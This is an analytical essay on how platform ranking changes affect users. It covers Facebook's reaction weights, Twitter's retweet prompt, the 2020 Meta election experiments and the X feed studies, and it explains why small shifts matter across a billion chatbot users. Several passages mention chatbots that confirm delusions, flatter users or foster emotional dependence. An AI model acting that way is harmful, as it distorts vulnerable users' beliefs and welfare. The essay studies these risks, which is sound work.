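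The case of the "angry" emoji is closer to a small behavioral update, because the argument was mainly about one number. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), reported that from 2017 Facebook counted every reaction emoji as five likes, although the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so indicates a stronger response. But the formula then showed users more of whatever drew that response. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, which would have brought them more of it.

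The weight fell slowly:

- In 2018 Facebook lowered all reactions to four likes.
- In 2019 its researchers confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and "toxic" political posts. Staff proposed cutting the value of "angry", perhaps to nothing, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute.
- In 2020 it lowered all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero.

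Company data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same, despite fears that it would fall. "Angry" was the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 63 billion likes, or about one for every 147. Apparently, a rarely used signal can still matter if it is concentrated on the worst posts. The size of the benefit is unknown, and the change to "angry" may not account for all of it. In the same round of changes, Facebook raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments, and its emergency measures for the November 2020 election followed soon after.

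Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the leaks by asking, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions?" and answering no. He correctly pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, but the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. The documents support that claim fairly well. They are much weaker evidence about how much angrier politics became as a result, since Facebook has not published its tests and the public has only the documents that leaked.

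### Twitter's extra step before a retweet

Twitter tried to calm people down before the 2020 US presidential election by changing its retweet button, which passes a post on to the user's followers. From 20 October, two weeks before the election, pressing the button prompted the user to write a *quote tweet*, a retweet with a comment added. Users could ignore the prompt and share the post as before, so Twitter had changed a default without removing an option.

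Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the two combined fell by 20%. These percentages imply that of every 100 shares before the change, about 94 were retweets and 6 were quote tweets. Afterward there were about 72 retweets and between 7 and 8 quote tweets. The prompt mainly made people share less, since it removed roughly 22 retweets and added fewer than two quote tweets.

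At first Twitter counted this as a success, because less sharing also meant fewer shares of misleading posts. But on 16 December it restored the ordinary retweet. It had hoped people would add context, but 45% of the additional quote tweets consisted of a single word, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. The change had failed by Twitter's standard, though a company that cared only about slowing all sharing might have kept it.

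Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, studied more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Retweets of the outlets fell by over 15% on average, but by around 20% for left-wing outlets and only 5% for right-wing ones, an effect that Twitter hadn't mentioned. The difference probably arose because conservative users were more willing to ignore the prompt. Outlets with poor records for accuracy lost no more than the others and perhaps somewhat less. The prompt was neutral and identical for everyone, but it shifted the balance of political news because people responded to it differently.

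These comparisons lack a public control group, and everyone got the prompt at about the same time, in the final weeks of an election campaign. Twitter had also paused some recommendations and added labels to misleading posts. Its figures are before-and-after counts, and news sharing might have changed without the prompt. Ershov and Morales partly address this by looking at college football. Retweets of teams from mostly Republican counties also fell less than those of teams from Democratic counties, which the election doesn't explain well. The uneven response is therefore somewhat better supported than the exact size of the overall drop.

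### What a test on users can't detect

Facebook tested its formula before launch, but the tests could not have revealed what the Polish party would do. Suppose a party's posts normally get 100,000 views a day, and a new formula increases the reach of its attacks by 30%. If Facebook tries the formula on 1% of users, a day of attacks gets 300 extra views, which the party's staff will never notice. After full release it gets 30,000 extra views, which they will soon notice. The test measures how users respond to posts written for the old formula, because publishers and parties start writing for the new one only when nearly everybody has it.

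A holdout group doesn't solve this problem. A party writes the same post for all its followers, so users whom Facebook kept on the old formula would also see angrier posts, and comparing them with everyone else would understate the effect. The longer the test ran, the more of the harm would appear in both groups.

Twitter gave some users a chronological feed for a long period and concluded that its ranking algorithm amplified politicians, especially those of right-leaning parties. Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who had worked at Facebook and was then a consultant to Twitter, pointed out to a US Senate subcommittee that politicians had adapted their posts to the existing algorithm and would adapt again if everyone's feed became chronological. He said it would be no surprise if key results then disappeared or reversed (Eckles, 2021, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic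 ranking*).

On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, and newspapers seem to have adjusted their posts within three weeks. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines of the same articles, and scored both for political slant by how closely their phrases matched those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. In the three weeks before the announcement, each point of slant in a print headline was associated with a gap of about 0.71 points between the headline and the post. In the three weeks after, that gap fell to 0.41 points. Views per post fell by about a quarter, but the share of viewers who commented or shared stayed the same, so editors were probably responding to Facebook rather than to a change in their readers.

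Shen's result covers only a few weeks. The posts moved closer to the print versions, but this doesn't show that they became moderate. Where the print headline was slanted, the posts on average became more slanted than before. Editors seem to have put less work into rewriting headlines for an audience they would no longer reach through Facebook.

No publisher can adapt to a change in a chatbot's tone in quite this way, but the change can still affect people outside the test group. If an update makes a chatbot more likely to take the user's side in a quarrel, someone who still has the old version may receive an angry message from a user who has the new one. An A/B test that compares the two would count the recipient as unaffected.

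## What do randomized experiments on social media feeds find?

Outsiders who studied Facebook's 2018 formula or Twitter's retweet prompt mostly had to rely on before-and-after comparisons. Randomized experiments, like A/B tests, compare users who get a different feed with a *control group* that keeps the ordinary one. Most of these experiments have found small effects on what people write or think, and several have found no detectable effect.

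### A week with fewer emotional posts

In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' feeds for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), one of whom worked at Facebook, reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They tested whether people pick up emotions from friends' posts that aren't addressed to anyone in particular.

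The experiment covered 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word of that kind. Each time the feed loaded, Facebook withheld between 10% and 90% of positive posts from some users and of negative posts from others, with the percentage depending on the user. The control groups lost a similar number of posts at random, so having less to read couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

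In the Facebook experiment reported in "Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks," people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every 10,000 they wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per 10,000. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. The paper argues that even the smallest would matter at Facebook's scale, because it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

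The 0.001 is probably a misprint. With two groups of equal size, an effect in standard deviations is roughly 2t/√n, where t is the test statistic and n is the number of people. The paper reports t = 2.71 for about 310,000 people, which gives 0.01. The same formula reproduces the paper's other three effect sizes. An effect of 0.01 standard deviations is still tiny, but ten times the number in the paper's argument about scale.

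A bigger limitation is that the researchers counted words and didn't measure moods. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back good news out of tact and feel no worse. The clearest change was in how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A company that tracks engagement would notice a fall of 3.3% long before it noticed any change in emotional tone.

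Facebook had not asked these users for permission. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they signed up. Cornell University, where the other two researchers had worked on the study, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, agreed that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules on consent. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

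The paper describes the experiment as one of Facebook's routine tests, in this case of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Probably nobody would have objected if Facebook had kept the results to itself, although the effect on users would have been the same. The later experiments on feeds asked people to take part, which is fairer to them but means that the results come from volunteers.

### Three months of different feeds in 2020

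Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and 17 outside academics set up a series of experiments. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarizes their methods and results. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers changed volunteers' feeds in one of three ways:

- They put posts in chronological order, newest first, on Facebook and Instagram.
- They removed all reshared posts on Facebook.
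- They moved posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages down the Facebook feed, which cut people's exposure to such sources by about a third.

These changes had large effects on what people saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that the chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People given this feed also spent much less time on both platforms. Those who lost reshares saw less political news and spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group.

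None of the three experiments detected a change in the main outcome, *affective polarization*, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. The chronological feed also had no detectable effect on voter turnout, and seeing less from like-minded sources changed none of eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

Guess and colleagues had enough participants to reliably detect effects on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, but they could easily have missed smaller ones. Their finding of "no detectable change" therefore rules out a large effect from three months on a different feed, but not a very small one.

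The volunteers were also unusual. In the reshare study, 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. The researchers weighted the results to represent users in general, but weighting can correct only for differences they measured. Michael Wagner, an academic whose job was to assess the collaboration, called the work rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

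### Did Meta change the control group?

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory posts. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that these "break-glass" measures had altered the control group's feed, which was meant to be Facebook's ordinary one. Guess and colleagues had compared this feed with the chronological one. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election.

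The emergency measures could have changed the result considerably. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts the algorithmic feed would otherwise have shown, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, a difference of 22%. On this rough calculation, nearly half of the algorithm's apparent advantage came from temporary measures. The real share may be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. It may be larger, because a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

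The public knows what some of the 63 measures did, but not the rest. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, drawing on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One measure demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they were hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts that contained keywords about voter fraud, but Facebook ended it on 30 November, about three weeks before the experiment finished, and brought it back after 6 January. The control group therefore had several different feeds during the experiment.

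According to Jackson, the study's researchers stood by their process and results and said they had always cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but this general caution does not disclose that the ranking system changed during the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique by other researchers, points out that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

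The objection is strongest against the finding about untrustworthy content. It does less damage to the finding about attitudes, but it means the researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. We can't tell whether a comparison with the normal one would have shown any effect on polarization. Bagchi and colleagues also note that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans before an experiment.

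### Hiding hostile posts on X

Researchers have since found a way to change feeds without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that reordered their X feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

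The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no change to feeds for the first three. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. Participants saw an average of about 158 posts a day, around 17 of them hostile. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% (roughly 15 posts a day) in the reduced group and raised it by 23% (roughly 4 posts a day) in the increased group.

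Afterward the researchers asked people how warmly they felt toward supporters of the opposing party, on a scale of 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (margin of error 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The direction of these effects is therefore better supported than their size. Short surveys within the feed also showed changes of about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the end of the study.

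About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. The researchers also found no significant change in likes, reshares or time spent on X. If X had made the same change itself and looked only at engagement and complaints, it could have concluded that the change had no effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Reordering a feed for long-time users shows how they respond when it gets better or worse, but not how the algorithm first affected them. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that initial effect by including people who weren't using the algorithm when the study began.

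In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which was the default and also showed posts from other accounts. The researchers recruited active US users, 76% of whom had the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The final sample was 4,965 people.

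Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. On an index of views about policy and current news, people who switched it on were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, while affective polarization and party loyalty didn't measurably change.

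Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political opinions. The estimated effect on the same index was 0.02 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD either way. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been around −0.12 SD, well outside that range. A lack of data doesn't explain the result, since three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

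### Why the effect outlasted the algorithm

A likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users posts from accounts they didn't already follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more posts from conservative political activists and fewer from news organizations. Some users followed the activists. Switching to the chronological feed would stop new recommendations, but these users would still see posts from the activists they had followed.

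Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on and no longer used those feeds. About 24% of the posts came from conservative accounts, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. This comparison includes only the small number of participants who installed an extension. But in the larger set of accounts the researchers could examine, people who switched the algorithm on were also more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off didn't follow noticeably different kinds of accounts afterward.

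The evidence has a gap because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, and were somewhat older and better educated than those who switched it off. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who choose their own settings may also differ in ways the surveys missed, such as how much they like to be in control.

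Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that we shouldn't expect removing an algorithm to undo the effects of past exposure to it. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, if people's opinions don't change when researchers remove an algorithm, we learn little about whether the algorithm helped form those opinions.

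Rolling back an update therefore may not undo all of its effects. On X, a full reversal would also require removing the accounts people followed in the meantime, which the company could hardly do without overriding its users' choices. A chatbot has no list of followed accounts, but it may keep memories from conversations that took place during a bad update, and its users may have formed habits or made decisions in that time. How much of this persists is unknown. To find out, a company would need to keep a holdout group that never gets the update and continue comparing it with other users for some time after the rollback. The company would also have a reason to roll back quickly, because these effects have less time to build up in two days than in seven weeks.

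### Six months of friendlier feeds

The longest of these experiments tested feeds designed to do some good. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five alternative algorithms with the platforms' own on Facebook, X and Reddit. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two themselves. Each of the five used a different approach:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
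- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

A browser extension applied these algorithms between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension installed for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Across all five algorithms, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's warmth toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, because they felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own. All five algorithms had estimated reductions in polarization, but only two of these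 were statistically significant individually, at 0.042 SD for the algorithm that also demoted outrage and 0.044 SD for the one that added news.

The polarization result is somewhat fragile. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent tests there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold by luck. Three outcomes passed, which is more than luck would usually produce, but the polarization result didn't meet the stricter 1% threshold. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

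The other effects were also small, and some were unwelcome. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD, mainly with the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extra news didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. So an update meant to help users can achieve its main aim and still make the product a little less pleasant.

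### Why the results differ

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length of change | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order, no reshares or fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | About 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news 0.12 SD more conservative; no change in polarization |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
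| X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder toward the other party |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five "prosocial" algorithms | Up to 6 months | Polarization 0.027 SD lower |

Some of the disagreement between these studies is only apparent. The effect that Stray and colleagues found on polarization is slightly smaller than what the Meta studies could reliably detect, so the two results are compatible. Neither the Meta studies nor the 2023 X study by Gauthier and colleagues found a change in affective polarization. The X study found a political effect only in opinions about policies and recent events, such as the Trump investigations. Feelings about the parties build up over many years, and people probably hold them more firmly than opinions about recent news.

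The kind of change also matters. Chronological order showed Facebook users less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content, and these changes could have pushed their attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted posts that they expected to make people hostile, and they recruited only people with at least some politics in their feeds. Around a third of the posts their participants saw were political. On Facebook in 2020, links to political news, a narrower category than political posts, made up 3.9% of what US adults saw.

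The week-long experiment produced a larger effect than the six-month one, at least on the temperature scale. Perhaps the effect fades as people get used to a new feed. But the six-month experiment also tested milder changes and applied them only on desktop computers, so people kept their usual feeds on their phones. Nobody has tested the same change for both a week and six months, so we can't separate these explanations.

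Whether an experiment switched a feature on or off explains part of the pattern. The Meta studies took features away from people who had used them for years, and so did the half of the X study that found no effect. Yet Piccardi and colleagues also took something away from existing users, and those users' attitudes did change. The follow-the-account mechanism could explain this, because a chronological feed keeps showing hostile posts from accounts the user follows, while the browser extension pushed such posts down whoever wrote them. Leaving a platform also removes posts from followed accounts. In another of the 2020 experiments, people who deactivated Facebook for six weeks before the election shifted away from Trump by 2.6 percentage points, but this result wasn't significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The explanation fits the results fairly well, but researchers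 proposed it after seeing most of them, and no experiment has compared these ways of removing content on the same platform at the same time.

Results can also go out of date. Allen and Tucker (2025) warn in *Platform-independent experiments on social media* that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings, and X has changed a great deal since 2023. The seven-week experiment on X tested one version of one company's algorithm, in one country, during one summer.

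### What changing a few thousand feeds can't show

All of these experiments measured average effects on participants, and an average effect can be zero even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose a new feed causes a crisis for one user in 10,000, which would be 100,000 people among a billion users. There is about an even chance that none of the roughly 7,000 people who received one of the prosocial algorithms would have had such a crisis, and a single case would barely change the average well-being measured by a survey.

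The experiments also left nearly everyone else's feed unchanged. When Guess and colleagues gave a volunteer a chronological feed, the volunteer's friends kept their algorithmic feeds. The algorithm still influenced which posts the friends saw and shared, so it indirectly affected what appeared in the volunteer's feed.

The change can also affect the control group, just as a party's angrier posts would reach Facebook users in a holdout group. If emotions spread through posts, as researchers concluded from the 2012 experiment, some participants would have passed their low mood on to friends in the control group.

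Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to testing whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at a few substations. The rest of the grid would absorb the extra load, and the lights would stay on everywhere. If the researchers raised demand at enough substations to bring down the grid, the lights would go out everywhere, including at the substations they had left alone. Either way, they would find no difference between the substations where they raised demand and the others, and could wrongly conclude that high demand doesn't cause blackouts.

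Small experiments could therefore miss a large effect, but that isn't evidence that one exists. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarization more if a platform used them for everyone, because friends would share calmer posts and popular accounts would have a reason to write them. That is plausible, but writers might also learn to phrase the same hostility in ways that the software rates as compassionate, just as publishers adapted to Facebook's formula. To find out, researchers would need to assign each group of connected people to a single feed and compare groups instead of individuals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had done this.

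## How can an effect too small to notice in one person matter across a billion?

Many of the effects in the feed experiments were a few hundredths of a standard deviation, far too small for people to notice in themselves. How much such an effect matters depends partly on how many people are already close to harm, which an average doesn't show.

### One small shift

Suppose that emotional dependence on a chatbot follows a normal distribution and becomes harmful 3 SD above the average. About 0.135% of people would be above that line, or 1.35 million in a billion. The company then makes the chatbot slightly warmer, and everyone becomes 0.03 SD more dependent, a shift about as large as the change in polarization from the "prosocial" feeds. Someone at the 50th percentile would move to the 51st percentile of the original distribution.

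Moving everyone up by 0.03 SD has the same effect as lowering the line from 3 SD to 2.97 SD. About 0.149% of people are above that point, so the update moves roughly 139,000 people per billion from just below the line to above it.

Counting the people who cross a threshold can exaggerate the damage. If dependence gets worse gradually, someone who moves from 2.98 to 3.01 SD is hardly worse off. The count means more when the threshold marks an event that either happens or doesn't, such as stopping medication.

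### Ten small shifts

Companies update their chatbots repeatedly. Ten shifts of 0.03 SD in the same direction add up to 0.3 SD and raise the share above the line to about 0.35%. This puts 2.1 million more people per billion above the line than at the start. Each shift moves more people over the line than the one before, because there are more people closer to the middle of the curve. The first shift adds 139,000 people and the tenth adds about 300,000.

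If each update were equally likely to raise or lower dependence, the typical net shift after ten would be only about 0.09 SD. But a company that keeps choosing the versions people like may keep shifting dependence in the same direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Among rated conversations, these got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed.

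### What a test can detect

Even if a company gives two groups of users the same chatbot, the groups' results will differ slightly by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% *power*). To meet both standards, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference between the groups.

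The averages of two groups of n users typically differ by chance by about √(2/n) SD. For a difference of 0.03 SD to be 2.8 times that size, each group needs n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.03)², or about 17,400 users.

Detecting the change by counting harmed users takes a far larger test. For rare events, the typical chance difference between two groups is roughly the square root of their combined number of cases. With 17,400 users per group, the company should expect about 23 harmed users on the old version and 26 on the new one. Chance typically produces a gap of about 7, which would hide the 3 extra cases. With 1.15 million users per group, it should expect about 1,550 and 1,710. That gap of 160 is 2.8 times the typical chance difference of 57, which meets the required ratio.

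| Versions compared | Extra people over the line, per billion | Users per group to detect the change in the average | Users per group to detect the extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after one shift (0.03 SD) | 139,000 | 17,400 | 1.15 million |
| Before and after all ten (0.3 SD) | 2.1 million | 175 | 8,400 |

Drift is therefore much easier to detect if the company compares its latest version with a much older one, for example by using a holdout group.

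OpenAI has enough users for either test, but academics who recruit a few thousand volunteers have too few to detect the extra cases. OpenAI would still have to identify the harmed users, and errors would increase the number of users it needs. If its software found every harmed user but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about seven to one, and the test would need about 9.3 million users per group.

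Measuring the average is a good substitute for counting cases only if nearly everyone shifts. If an update pushed 139,000 people in a billion up by one standard deviation (SD) and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.00014 SD. Detecting that rise would take more than 800 million users per group.

### How many users already show signs of trouble

The shares in the example are similar to published estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three rates, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted them into numbers of people.

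| Sign | Share of weekly users | People among 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

If the rates were the same at 1.2 billion weekly users, the numbers would be 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million. This is a guess, because OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a higher user count but no new rates.

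OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of these signs, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how often the signs appeared in real use. Its system can't catch a useful share of such conversations without some false positives. OpenAI gave no margins of error and warned that the estimates "may change materially". The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The rates give a rough idea of how many people might be unusually sensitive to a change in ChatGPT's replies. They don't show how many cases ChatGPT caused or made worse, because some people would have these problems without it.

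Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. These are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's shares of users.

A language model did the rating, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But that standard counts "moderate" as a match for "severe", so the agreement is weak evidence that the rate of severe cases is right. Sharma and colleagues also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion. The calculation assumes that the chatbot's replies and users resemble Claude's.

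### Many people at small risk

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in the 1980s that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but because they had 78% of all births, they had 51% of the babies with the condition. Mothers of 40 and over had a much higher risk but only 13% of the affected babies.

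Rose distinguished two kinds of prevention. A company can find and protect the users most at risk, as OpenAI does when it sends sensitive conversations to safer models, or it can make the default slightly better for everyone. Protecting only high-risk users misses cases among people who seemed fine.

He also explained why a universal cause is hard to find. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because only people's susceptibility would vary. Similarly, once every user has an update, researchers studying those who had a crisis may find that they were already vulnerable and miss the update's contribution.

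Rose's argument doesn't establish that most of the harm from chatbots falls on ordinary users. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If the risk is this concentrated, targeted protection could prevent much of the harm.

The example also assumes that the whole curve moves together. In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), Rose found some support for this in data on 52 populations from 32 countries. Populations with higher average blood pressure had more people with hypertension (a correlation of 0.85), and those that drank more on average had more heavy drinkers (0.97). The alcohol correlation may be partly arithmetic, since heavy drinkers themselves raise the average.

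Body weight doesn't fit the pattern as well. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, an analysis of surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that when average BMI rose, thin women gained very little and heavy women gained more. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubt that shifting a whole population's weight is the best way to prevent obesity.

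A warmer chatbot could likewise have a larger effect on people who are already dependent. If people near the line shifted by 0.06 SD instead of 0.03, about 291,000 per billion would cross it. If the curve instead had somewhat fatter tails (a logistic distribution) and the same 0.135% above the line, a uniform shift of 0.03 SD would move only about 75,000 per billion across it. We can't tell from the average alone which of these numbers is closest.

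### A small effect on millions of voters

Facebook's experiments with voting reminders are among the best measured cases of a small effect at scale. The outcome is also clear-cut, since a person either votes or doesn't. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a reminder at the top of their feeds, with pictures of up to six friends who had said they'd voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with about 613,000 who saw no reminder.

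Researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. A reminder to vote that included pictures of users' friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or about one extra voter for every 256 people. The same reminder without the pictures, shown to another 611,000 users, had no detectable effect.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder directly produced about 60,000 votes, fewer than the 234,000 you get by multiplying 0.39% by 60 million. They applied the effect to users they could match, scaled the result up to cover voters whose records they hadn't obtained, and assumed that the reminder had no effect on people they couldn't match. They also estimated that another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had seen the reminder. This second estimate is less certain because it also depends on who counts as a close friend and how many each user has.

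Even the direct estimate is uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, or roughly 9,000 to 110,000 votes. The range is wide for an experiment on 61 million people because its precision depends mostly on the smaller group, those who saw no reminder. About a tenth of all users had matching records, so the comparison probably included only about 60,000 people from that group.

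Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. The simple comparison was too noisy to rule out zero. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimated increase in turnout was 0.24 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated about 90,000 extra votes from the direct effect, or 270,000 including the effect on close friends. Two experiments with similar results make it fairly likely that the effect is real, though its size is still unclear.

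### Where the multiplication can fail

In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) object to a common argument that small effects in psychology matter because they add up over time and across people. They want evidence that a particular effect does add up. As a remedy, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues propose in *Not all effects are indispensable* that researchers state what could strengthen or weaken an effect outside the study.

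People may get used to a warmer chatbot, or notice the flattery and discount it. Their mood may also return to its usual level, as it often does after larger life changes. Ten shifts won't add up to 0.3 SD if each fades before the next update.

Effects can also cancel across people. Suppose an update moves half of users up by 0.03 SD and half down by the same amount. Some people cross the line in each direction, and the net increase is only about 6,000 per billion. Larger effects cancel much less completely. If the shifts are 0.3 SD instead, the average still doesn't change, but about 625,000 more people per billion end up above the line.

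Some small effects are noise. Suppose a test with 17,400 users per group finds a shift of 0.03 SD. Given the margin of error, the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.009 to 0.051 SD, which in the example means between 40,000 and 244,000 extra people per billion. Multiplying by a billion increases the absolute uncertainty but doesn't change it relative to the estimate. Primbs and colleagues add that in big datasets almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else. Random assignment largely removes that problem, but it can't make up for a poor measure of dependence.

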